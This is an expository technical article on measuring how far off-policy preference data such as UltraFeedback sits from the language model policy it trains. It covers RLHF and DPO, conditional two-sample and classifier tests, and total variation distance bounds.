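# Measuring how far preference data sits from the policy it is meant to train

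## What is preference data, and when is it off-policy?

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a judge liked better. Developers use them late in the training of a language model, once it can predict text and follow instructions, to shift it towards the kind of answer people want. The judge may be a person or another language model, and the responses may come from the model in training, other models, or people. When the model in training did not write the responses, researchers call the data off-policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions.

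A language model's policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses. For a prompt $x$ the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

The model samples a response by drawing tokens one after another from these probabilities. The formula also applies to text from other sources, so every stored response has a probability under the model being trained, however small.

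### From prompt to training signal

In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, a reason and a new date; the other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. An annotator picks the first. The dataset stores this choice as a preference pair, made up of the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected response $y_l$ (for "lose"). The pair does not record who or what wrote either response.

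Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to learn from such pairs. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the process begins with a model that has had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training on example answers. That model writes two responses to each prompt, and people mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a score $r(x,y)$. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

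$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the judge prefers the first response, and a two-point lead for that response gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

In the last stage the policy itself changes. It samples responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

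$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence takes responses from the current policy and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each is now than under the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of that drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it holds the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason assumes that the reward model learned from responses like the reference policy's own. If other models wrote the preference data, the penalty still ties the policy to its starting point, but that may no longer be where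 the reward model had its examples.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. For any reward function the best policy has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

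$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one response's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but probabilities from two language models. Let $\rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the log-ratio of a response, the amount by which training has raised its log-probability (negative if training has lowered it). The loss, averaged over all pairs, is then

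$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

A gradient step on this loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Each pair's weight in the gradient depends on how badly the policy currently ranks it, as measured by the log-ratios in the formula. On the first step the policy and reference are identical, so the log-ratios are all zero and every pair gets a weight of one half, whoever wrote the responses. The weight then falls towards zero for pairs that the policy learns to rank correctly.

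The net change in a response's probability can differ from the push the loss gives it, because all responses share the same parameters. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that the loss depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one drops faster. In a run with the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, the margin widened while the chosen response's log-probability drifted down.

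### Where off-policy data come from

The DPO loss can be computed for any pair of texts. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this as an advantage because it makes DPO suitable when another model generated the responses. The original recipe, however, sampled both responses from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, recognised that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets than generate and label new responses, and that the model behind a public dataset might be unavailable. In that case, they first fine-tuned the starting model on the dataset's chosen responses and used the result as the reference. This partly reduces the mismatch by moving the model towards the data before preference training begins.

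The standard example is UltraFeedback. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets, including user conversations with ChatGPT and tests of truthfulness. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which gave 255,864 responses in total. The pool included three commercial systems (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard), ten models related to Meta's LLaMA with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and four open models unrelated to LLaMA, such as Falcon-40B-Instruct. To vary the responses further, they added a "principle", such as a reminder to be truthful, to the system prompt before each response.

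GPT-4 then received the four responses to each instruction together and scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. Any two responses with different overall scores can form a preference pair, up to six per instruction. Cui and colleagues list 340,025 pairs.

UltraFeedback deliberately includes several sizes of model from one family, so that a single writing style appears at several levels of quality and a reward model can't use style as a shortcut. Because the responses come from 17 models, they don't follow any single model's distribution. If someone trains LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which is in the pool, four uniform draws from the 17 would include its own responses for just under a quarter of the instructions, and those responses were generated with a principle added to the system prompt. For a model outside the pool, the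 share is zero.

The alternative is to let the model being trained write the responses. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, sampled several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the starting checkpoint, scored them with a reward model, and kept the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. They used the same reward model to label the off-policy pairs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise replaced UltraFeedback's labels with those of a single preference model. "Off-policy" describes the source of the responses, and if the judge changed along with the source, it would be hard to separate their effects.

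Fully online training never freezes the dataset. In online AI feedback, which the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, the current model writes two responses at every iteration, a language model picks the better one, and the update uses that pair. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain that offline and online training can share the prompts, the loss and the hyperparameters, and differ only in the distribution $\mu$ that supplies the responses. In offline training, $\mu$ is given by a fixed dataset, while in online training it is the current model's own distribution, $\pi_\theta$.

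### What counts as on-policy

Researchers use "on-policy" in a looser and a stricter sense. Li and Khashabi apply it to responses from either the starting checkpoint or the current policy, and they note that in the reinforcement learning literature it covers only the current policy. Sun and colleagues use the stricter sense, defining on-policy sampling as sampling under the model's current parameters. Responses from the starting checkpoint are on-policy throughout training in the looser sense, but only until the first update in the stricter sense.

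A less common definition depends on how probable a response is under the policy, rather than on which model wrote it. *P²-DPO* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, counts a response as on-policy if the reference policy gives it a probability above some small constant. This has some basis, since another model may well write a sentence that the policy could easily have produced. But a response's probability generally falls as it gets longer, which makes a fixed threshold hard to apply literally. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, and a threshold low enough to admit it would also admit almost any short answer.

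Under all these definitions, whether data is off-policy depends on both the dataset and the model being trained. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, uses responses from aya-3B as on-policy data for aya-3B and as off-policy data for EuroLLM-9B. A single pair can also contain one response of each kind. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, builds on the UltraFeedback pipeline with newer models and adds pairs in which the model being trained wrote one response and an outside model wrote the other.

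Preference data can also be off-policy to different degrees. Lanchantin and colleagues control the degree with $s$, the number of updates between each copy of the trained model's latest parameters to the generating model. At $s=1$ training is fully online, and at $s=\infty$ all responses come from the starting checkpoint. They also ran values of 5, 10 and 100. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, vary how many responses they sample from the policy at a time and how many gradient steps reuse each response. If they sample 256 responses and use 64 per update, the fourth update trains on responses from a policy three updates old.

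Engineers who build large reinforcement learning systems, where generation and training run side by side, use the same unit. *DORA* (2026) limits how many versions the policy that wrote a response can lag behind the one being trained, and *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests gaps of up to 128 steps.

Counting updates works only when an earlier version of the same model generated the data. Even then the count is a rough guide, since a hundred tiny updates may change a model less than ten large ones. The count is meaningless for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, because some of the responses come from GPT-4 and Falcon, which are not earlier versions of that model. Measuring that gap requires comparing the distributions themselves.

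### How researchers score the trained model

Most studies of preference data report a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which the trained model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge, also GPT-4 Turbo in the standard setup, gives the probability that the trained model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, and it favors long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that the baseline model's own raw win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail.

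To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the instruction's difficulty and the difference in length. They then set the length term to zero to predict the win rate for answers of equal length. With this correction, the same model's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

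The score still depends on the judge. Dubois and colleagues report that Mistral Large scored 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself, although the order of the five models they compared stayed the same. Lanchantin and colleagues report that one Llama model, after offline DPO, scored 53.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 38.3% with GPT-4o. Win rates from different papers are therefore comparable only when they use the same judge, and gains within one paper are safer to interpret than absolute scores. With UltraFeedback, GPT-4 wrote some of the responses and labelled all of them, and a closely related model usually judges the result, so a trained model could gain by learning the preferences of that model family.

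### The choice before training

Ready-made pairs are still widely used. Lambert lists several open models from 2025 that were trained with DPO, though he thinks the method can produce a solid model but not the best one. He also describes a recipe, used for Olmo 3, that deliberately takes both responses from outside models, for instance a chosen response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

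The surest way for a developer to tell whether a downloaded dataset suits their model is to train one copy of the model on the dataset and another on fresh responses from the model, then compare the two. This requires two training runs and an evaluation. Sun and colleagues found that the better source of data differs from one model to the next, so the developer has to repeat the comparison for each new model.

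A less demanding check would need only samples. The developer would give the model the dataset's prompts and compare its responses with the stored ones, using a two-sample test, which assesses whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The result might not predict how much the model gains from training. No published study appears to have run such a test on a preference dataset and then compared the result with the trained model's performance.

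## Which samples should be compared?

A developer who wants to run such a test must first decide what goes on each side of the comparison. A two-sample test can react to any difference between the samples, including differences that have nothing to do with who wrote the responses. One can write the distribution behind a set of preference pairs as a product:

$$p(x)\;\mu(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\;P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

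Here $p$ supplies the prompts, $\mu$ supplies two responses to each prompt, and the last factor is the judge. The prompts may differ from the policy's usual ones, for instance if most of the dataset is coding questions. The responses to a given prompt may differ from the policy's because another model wrote them.

The pairing can also differ while the responses stay the same. Suppose a judge ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst. We can pair them as A–B and C–D or as A–D and B–C. Both arrangements use each response once, but B is rejected in the first and chosen in the second. Finally, the labels can differ even when the responses and pairs are the same. A judge with opposite preferences would swap chosen and rejected in every pair, and DPO would then push the policy in the opposite direction.

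The off-policy gap concerns only how responses to a given prompt differ. A developer could remove it by having the policy answer the dataset's prompts afresh, but this would not fix badly chosen prompts or an unreliable judge. A test of the gap therefore has to compare the dataset's responses with the policy's responses to the same prompts. If the developer instead compared UltraFeedback's responses with the policy's answers to customers, the test could tell the two sets apart by topic alone, even if the same model had written both.

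### Testing at the same prompt

Statisticians call this problem conditional two-sample testing. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, define it as testing whether two populations have the same distribution once one accounts for some other variable. Here that variable is the prompt, and the null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is

$$\mu(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

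An ordinary two-sample test can use permutation. The analyst computes a measure of the difference between the samples, then shuffles the source labels many times, recomputing the measure each time. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. If the two sources are the same, the labels are arbitrary, so the test keeps false alarms at the chosen rate (usually 5%) whatever the measure.

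The argument fails when the two sources answered different prompts. The same model may answer a legal question formally and a greeting casually, and shuffling the labels treats those answers as interchangeable. Lee and colleagues prove that if the conditioning variable is continuous and nothing more is known about the distributions, any test that limits false alarms to 5% has at most a 5% chance of detecting a real difference.

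The fact that prompts are discrete does not help by itself. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) shows, for a closely related problem, that the important factor is how often the same value repeats. Two separately collected sets of long prompts would almost never share a prompt, so statisticians need extra assumptions, such as that similar prompts get similar responses.

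Our developer can avoid the problem by having the policy respond to the same prompts as the stored data, then shuffling the source labels within each prompt. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) calls this fix simple and well known for categorical variables. If a prompt has one stored response and one from the policy, each shuffle has a 50% chance of swapping their labels. If it has one stored response and nine from the policy, each of the ten is equally likely to carry the "stored" label, provided the policy wrote them all.

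A permutation test must shuffle whole responses. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compare models using similarity scores between pairs of responses, and they warn against shuffling the scores themselves because those scores are correlated.

### How many responses per prompt

The nearest published example addresses a different problem. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether companies that sell access to Llama models serve the same model that Meta released. They sampled both versions on the same prompts and measured the difference with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance built from similarities between texts. With 25 prompts and about ten 50-token responses per prompt from each source, their best test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions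 of a model, meaning it typically detected the change in about three out of four trials.

A preference dataset usually has two to four responses per prompt, and the developer can add responses only from the policy. Gao and colleagues tested a similar imbalance by keeping ten responses per prompt from one source and increasing the number from the other from ten to 400. Most of their tests gained only a little power. Power did rise when they increased the number of prompts from one to 100, with ten samples for each. Since preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of prompts, using more of them is probably the better way to make the test sensitive.

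If each source gives only one response per prompt, we can't tell how much its responses to that prompt vary. Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, address this by comparing each pair of responses with the pairs at the most similar prompts. Applying this method to text requires a numerical representation in which nearby prompts call for similar answers.

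They also give a procedure for cases where one source can produce as many samples as needed, as a policy can. The developer draws $M+1$ policy responses to each prompt and sets one aside for comparison. Substituting each of the other $M$ for the stored response gives $M$ values of the statistic with no gap present, and the stored response itself gives one more. If the policy wrote the stored responses, that last value is equally likely to have any rank among the $M+1$ values, so the false-alarm rate holds even in small samples. At the 5% level, $M$ must be at least 20, or 21 policy responses per prompt, for their guarantee that the test will eventually detect any real difference to hold.

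### Decoding settings and the choice of policy

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it out. Gao and colleagues sampled three models at temperature 1 and again at 0.5 or 1.5, and their test distinguished the two sets of samples in at least 97% of trials, although the weights were identical. A change in temperature can also look like a change in quality. When Li and Khashabi raised the temperature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.7 to 2 and 3, the reward model's scores fell.

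If the policy is supposed to have written the dataset, the developer should sample from it with the recorded temperature, length limit and system prompt. If other models or people wrote the text, there is no temperature to match. Sampling at temperature 1 draws from the distribution $\pi$ whose probabilities enter the DPO loss. Sampling at the temperature the developer would use to generate replacement data is more practical, since it shows how far the replacements would differ from the existing data.

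Hidden instructions can cause the same problem. In *Just Say What You Want* (2024), the current policy writes the chosen response after a prefix asking for an answer that merits 10 out of 10, and the rejected one after a prefix naming a different score. If the developer compares these responses with samples the policy writes without a prefix, the test may find a gap even though the same policy wrote both sets.

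The developer also has to choose which version of the policy to sample. Only the starting policy exists before training, so it is the natural choice for deciding whether to use a dataset. If the developer follows Rafailov and colleagues and first fine-tunes on the chosen responses, the fine-tuned model becomes the starting policy. The developer should then keep some prompts out of the fine-tuning and use them for the comparison, because the model may repeat memorised responses to prompts it was trained on.

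The current policy is the right comparison for tracking the gap during training, and it can move away from the data quickly. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B with a small learning rate, and after 42 steps their test detected the change more than half the time. This held even when the fine-tuning data were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. A dataset that passes against the starting policy could therefore fail against the current one soon after training begins.

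The final policy doesn't exist yet when the choice has to be made, but one can approximate it. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) takes candidate responses from the fine-tuned starting model and uses their rewards to select a subset that resembles samples from the estimated optimal policy. Data built this way is meant to differ from the starting policy, so a test against that policy would flag the difference as a fault.

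### The best-of-five problem

Selection can make a dataset fail the test even when the policy generated every response. To bring their data closer to on-policy, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the starting model at temperature 0.8. They scored the five with a ranking model called PairRM, kept the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected, and discarded the other three. The chosen responses don't follow the policy's distribution, because each is the highest-scoring of five samples.

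Suppose that quality $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so that an average policy response scores 1/2. The best of five scores below $u$ only if all five do, which has probability $u^5$. As *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives for any number of draws, the density of the best is the derivative of this, $5u^4$, and its mean is

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot 5u^4\,du = \frac{5}{6}$$

By symmetry, the worst of five has an average quality of 1/6. Someone who saw only a response's quality, and guessed "chosen" whenever it exceeded 0.67, could tell chosen responses from ordinary policy samples about 77% of the time.

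This holds even if real quality scores aren't uniform, because only the ranking matters. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the general rule that taking the best of $n$ multiplies a response's probability by $nF^{n-1}$, where $F$ is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher. With $n=5$, the best responses become five times as likely and a median one about 0.31 times as likely. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), when no two responses have the same reward, the KL divergence from the policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 0.81 for $n=5$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds this figure accurate when the policy has many possible responses relative to $n$, and too high when it has few. For example, if the policy always gives the same answer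 to a sum, selection changes nothing and the divergence is zero.

The remedy is to apply the same selection to the policy's new samples. For the SimPO data, the developer would draw five responses per prompt at temperature 0.8, score them with PairRM, and compare the best with the stored chosen response and the worst with the stored rejected one. If the policy wrote the dataset, the new and stored responses would then have the same distribution. For UltraFeedback, scoring four policy responses with the same judge would separate the effect of other models having written the data from the effect of selecting responses by score. If people judged the original responses, a reward model can only approximate their choices.

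Some filters remove prompts as well as responses. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) drops a prompt if the model produces no acceptable response in five tries. The developer should then use only the remaining prompts and keep sampling until a response passes the filter.

Edited responses should instead be compared with the policy's unedited samples. In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024), the current policy writes a response and a second component, the "response improver", refines it before any filtering. If the developer also ran the improver on the policy's new samples, its wording would appear on both sides of the comparison and hide a real gap.

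Pooling the chosen and rejected responses sometimes removes the need to repeat the selection. If the policy wrote two responses and the dataset kept both, the pool is an ordinary sample from the policy, whichever one the judge preferred. If the dataset kept only the best and worst of five, the pool has the right mean quality, 1/2, but the wrong distribution, with a density of 2.5 at either extreme and only 0.31 in the middle. A test sensitive to quality would still detect that difference.

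Pooling the chosen and rejected responses can also hide a difference in how far each group sits from the policy. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset in which experts wrote the chosen response in 91% of pairs, while the rejected responses came from several models. It has 5,329 distinct rejected responses and only 2,357 distinct chosen ones, so a pooled result would mostly reflect the rejected side. Testing the two sides separately is safer. The developer should also remove duplicates first, because the dataset's 5,386 pairs use each chosen response more than twice on average, and the copies would make the result look more certain than it is.

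### How big is a small gap?

With enough samples, a statistical test will detect even a trivial difference. Responses written by GPT-4 or by people are already expected to differ from the policy's, so the size of the gap is more informative than the test result. Rauba and colleagues report the size of a change separately from its p-value, and they compare the similarity between two sets of responses with the similarity within one set.

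The developer can get a baseline in the same way, by drawing two independent batches from the policy, with the same prompts, settings and selection as in the real test, and comparing them. When Gao and colleagues compared models with themselves at the 5% significance level, their test gave false positives in 4% to 7% of trials. A much higher rate would suggest a fault in the procedure, such as a different prompt format in one batch.

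The distance to a nearby model then gives a reference for a small gap. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, replaced the usual null hypothesis of no difference with one that allows a distance up to a tolerance $\epsilon$. They compared the toxicity scores of responses from versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct. Changing only the sampling settings produced a distance of 0.0038, while a version tuned to refuse less was 20 times as far away, at 0.076. With the tolerance at 0.0038, their test always flagged all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. It flagged fewer at higher tolerances.

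For preference data, the distance between the policy and its own checkpoint from a few dozen updates later would be a sensible reference for a small gap. The distance to a model from another family can be the reference for a large one. Gao and colleagues found that one company's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the released weights, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Such figures depend on the distance measure, the prompts and the length of the responses, so the developer has to measure both reference distances in the same setup as the dataset.

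## What does a classifier test measure?

In a classifier two-sample test, the developer trains a classifier to tell the stored responses from the policy's fresh ones, then measures its accuracy on responses it has not seen. If both sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can beat chance on average, which is 50% when the samples are equally large.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, give the procedure in five steps:

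1. Label every stored response 1 and every policy response 0, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the labelled responses and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier to estimate the probability that a response carries the label 1.
4. Predict 1 for each held-out response whose probability exceeds one half, and compute the share of correct predictions.
5. Compare this accuracy with the values that chance would produce.

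With preference data, all responses to a prompt should go on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise, a classifier could memorise the training labels for a prompt and apply them to the held-out responses to that prompt.

When the sources are the same, each held-out prediction is right with probability one half. For a large number $n$ of held-out responses, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean $1/2$ and variance $1/(4n)$. Suppose the classifier gets 55% of 1,000 held-out responses right. The standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so the result is 3.2 standard deviations above chance ($z = 3.2$). If the classifier gets 55% of 10,000 right, $z = 10$. The p-value drops from about 0.0008 to about $10^{-23}$, although the gap between the sources is the same.

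A p-value therefore can't serve as a distance, and it can stay the same when the distance changes. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the test on artificial data with a small difference and with a large one. Accuracy was 53.1% for the small difference and 64.9% for the large one, but the p-value was 0.012 both times, probably because a permutation test with few shuffles can't return a smaller value.

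More held-out data makes small gaps easier to detect. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a developer whose classifier has a true accuracy of 52% has a 35% chance of detecting the gap with 1,000 held-out responses and a 99% chance with 10,000. A flexible classifier can detect subtler differences but needs more training examples, which leaves fewer for the test.

### From accuracy to total variation distance

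Accuracy itself does correspond to a distance. For a given prompt, the best possible classifier predicts "stored" whenever the dataset's distribution $\mu$ gives the response a higher probability than the policy $\pi$ does. With equal numbers from each source, its accuracy is

$$a^* = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \max\{\mu(y \mid x), \pi(y \mid x)\}$$

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, and each distribution sums to one. The accuracy is therefore

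$$a^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\pi), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\pi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |\mu(y \mid x) - \pi(y \mid x)|$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same response. Over many prompts, the best accuracy a classifier can reach gives the average distance.

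No classifier can beat the best one, so a true accuracy of $a$ implies a distance of at least $2a - 1$. The appendix to *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) contains a full proof. An accuracy of 55% implies a distance of at least 0.10, so at least a tenth of the dataset's probability would have to move to other responses for the two distributions to match.

The bound holds for any classifier, but it is tight only for a nearly optimal one, as *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) points out. An accuracy of 50% could mean that there is no gap or that the classifier failed to find one. A classifier that reads the response without the prompt also gives a valid bound, though perhaps a lower one.

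Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, allow for the sampling error in the measured accuracy. They take the classifier's accuracy on each source separately, $\hat A_0$ and $\hat A_1$, and compute

$$\hat\lambda = \hat A_0 + \hat A_1 - 1 - 1.64\,\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard error of the sum. In large samples the true distance is below $\hat\lambda$ at most 5% of the time. If both accuracies are 55%, the bound is 0.05 with 1,000 held-out responses and 0.08 with 10,000. As data accumulate it approaches 0.10 and stops, whereas the z-score keeps growing.

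Michel and Näf also show that a classifier test with the usual cutoff of 0.5 can miss a rare difference. They compared 10,000 points from one distribution with 10,000 from a mixture that was 99% the same distribution and 1% another. At a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier did no better than chance (p = 0.65). At 0.7, it flagged 75 points from the mixture and 13 from the other sample (p = 0.0009). A developer whose dataset contains a few responses from another source among thousands of the policy's own would face the same problem.

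### When one sample is much larger

If the developer draws 19 policy responses for every stored one, a classifier can reach 95% accuracy by always predicting "policy". Hediger, Michel and Näf (*On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, 2019) prove that when the samples differ in size, a test based on the most accurate classifier can miss a real difference however much data there is. They instead average the accuracies on the two sources, so that each counts equally, and label a response "stored" when its estimated probability of being stored exceeds the share of stored responses in the training data, here 0.05, rather than one half. With this cutoff, the best classifier's two accuracies again sum to one plus the total variation distance.

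*From Imbalance to Evidence* (Zhou and Yu, 2026) measured what happens without such a correction to the cutoff. It compared 100 artificial data points with between 400 and 19,900 others from the same distribution, using a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time. The false alarm rate was about 2% to 3% at a ratio of 19 to 1, and zero at 199 to 1. A test that gives so few false alarms also misses real differences, and in the paper's simulations it could lose power as the larger sample grew.

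Their remedy divides the larger training sample into blocks the size of the smaller one. They train one classifier per block, test them all on the same held-out data, and combine the p-values with a rule that allows for their dependence. They then swap the training and held-out halves and repeat. Power often rose with the size of the larger sample, but the false alarm rate also rose to about 7% at the most extreme ratio. A developer with several policy responses per prompt could put the first response to every prompt in one block, the second in another, and so on. With tens of thousands of prompts, one policy response per stored response would usually be enough and would avoid the imbalance.

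### From class probabilities to density ratios

Accuracy depends only on which side of the cutoff a prediction falls, so a response with a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one with 0.99. The probabilities themselves contain more information. If $q$ is the share of stored responses in the training data, and $c(x,y)$ is the classifier's probability that a response is a stored one, Bayes' rule gives

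$$\frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{c(x,y)}{1-c(x,y)}$$

The left side is the density ratio, which compares how probable the response is under the two sources. With equal numbers of samples from each source, $c = 0.9$ means that the response is nine times as probable under the dataset as under the policy. If one in ten training responses comes from the dataset, $c = 0.5$ gives the same ratio. These figures are exact only if the classifier's probabilities are correct.

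*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) uses the average logarithm of this ratio over the stored responses as the test statistic. If the true ratio were known, a test based on it would be the most powerful possible, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The average also estimates the KL divergence from the policy to the dataset, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$. *Classification Logit Two-Sample Testing by Neural Networks* (Cheng and Cloninger, 2019) subtracts the average log-odds, $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, of one held-out sample from that of the other, which estimates the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Its test finds the distribution of this difference expected by chance by shuffling the held-out labels, without retraining the classifier.

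In one comparison, Cai and colleagues drew 100 points from each of two 100-dimensional normal distributions with different means. Every test based on accuracy had less power than the test based on the same classifier's probabilities. Cheng and Cloninger's statistic also beat accuracy on artificial data and images of handwritten digits. The loss of power from using accuracy may be limited, however. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, 2016) found that for normal distributions with different means, a simple accuracy test improves with more data at the best possible rate and may be worse only by a small constant factor. A developer with plenty of prompts can make up for this factor with a larger sample.

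### How easily classifiers tell language models apart

Language models are very easy to distinguish. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same prompts and collected 11,000 texts from each, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, to predict which model wrote each text. With five commercial chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the fine-tuned model was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. The table shows their results for pairs of models or settings, with the lower bound $2a-1$ that each accuracy $a$ implies.

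| Texts compared | Accuracy | Total variation distance, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned models from different families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral) | 96.1–99.9% | 0.92–1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction tuning | 96.8% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 instruct, 14 and 72 billion parameters | 85.5% | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 instruct, 14 and 32 billion parameters | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| One Llama model, most likely token each time and random sampling | 59.6% | 0.19 |

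The highest accuracy for any pair of Qwen2.5 instruct models was 85.5%. Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) also found that related models are harder to separate. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, they collected about 3 million texts from 12 models, and their classifiers mostly confused similar ones, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Sun, Yin and colleagues call the accuracies for different sampling methods only marginally better than chance. But in a two-sample test, an accuracy of 59.6% on 2,000 validation texts would give $z = 8.6$. Because a test combines many responses, Gao and colleagues could reliably detect a change of temperature even though each response provides little evidence on its own.

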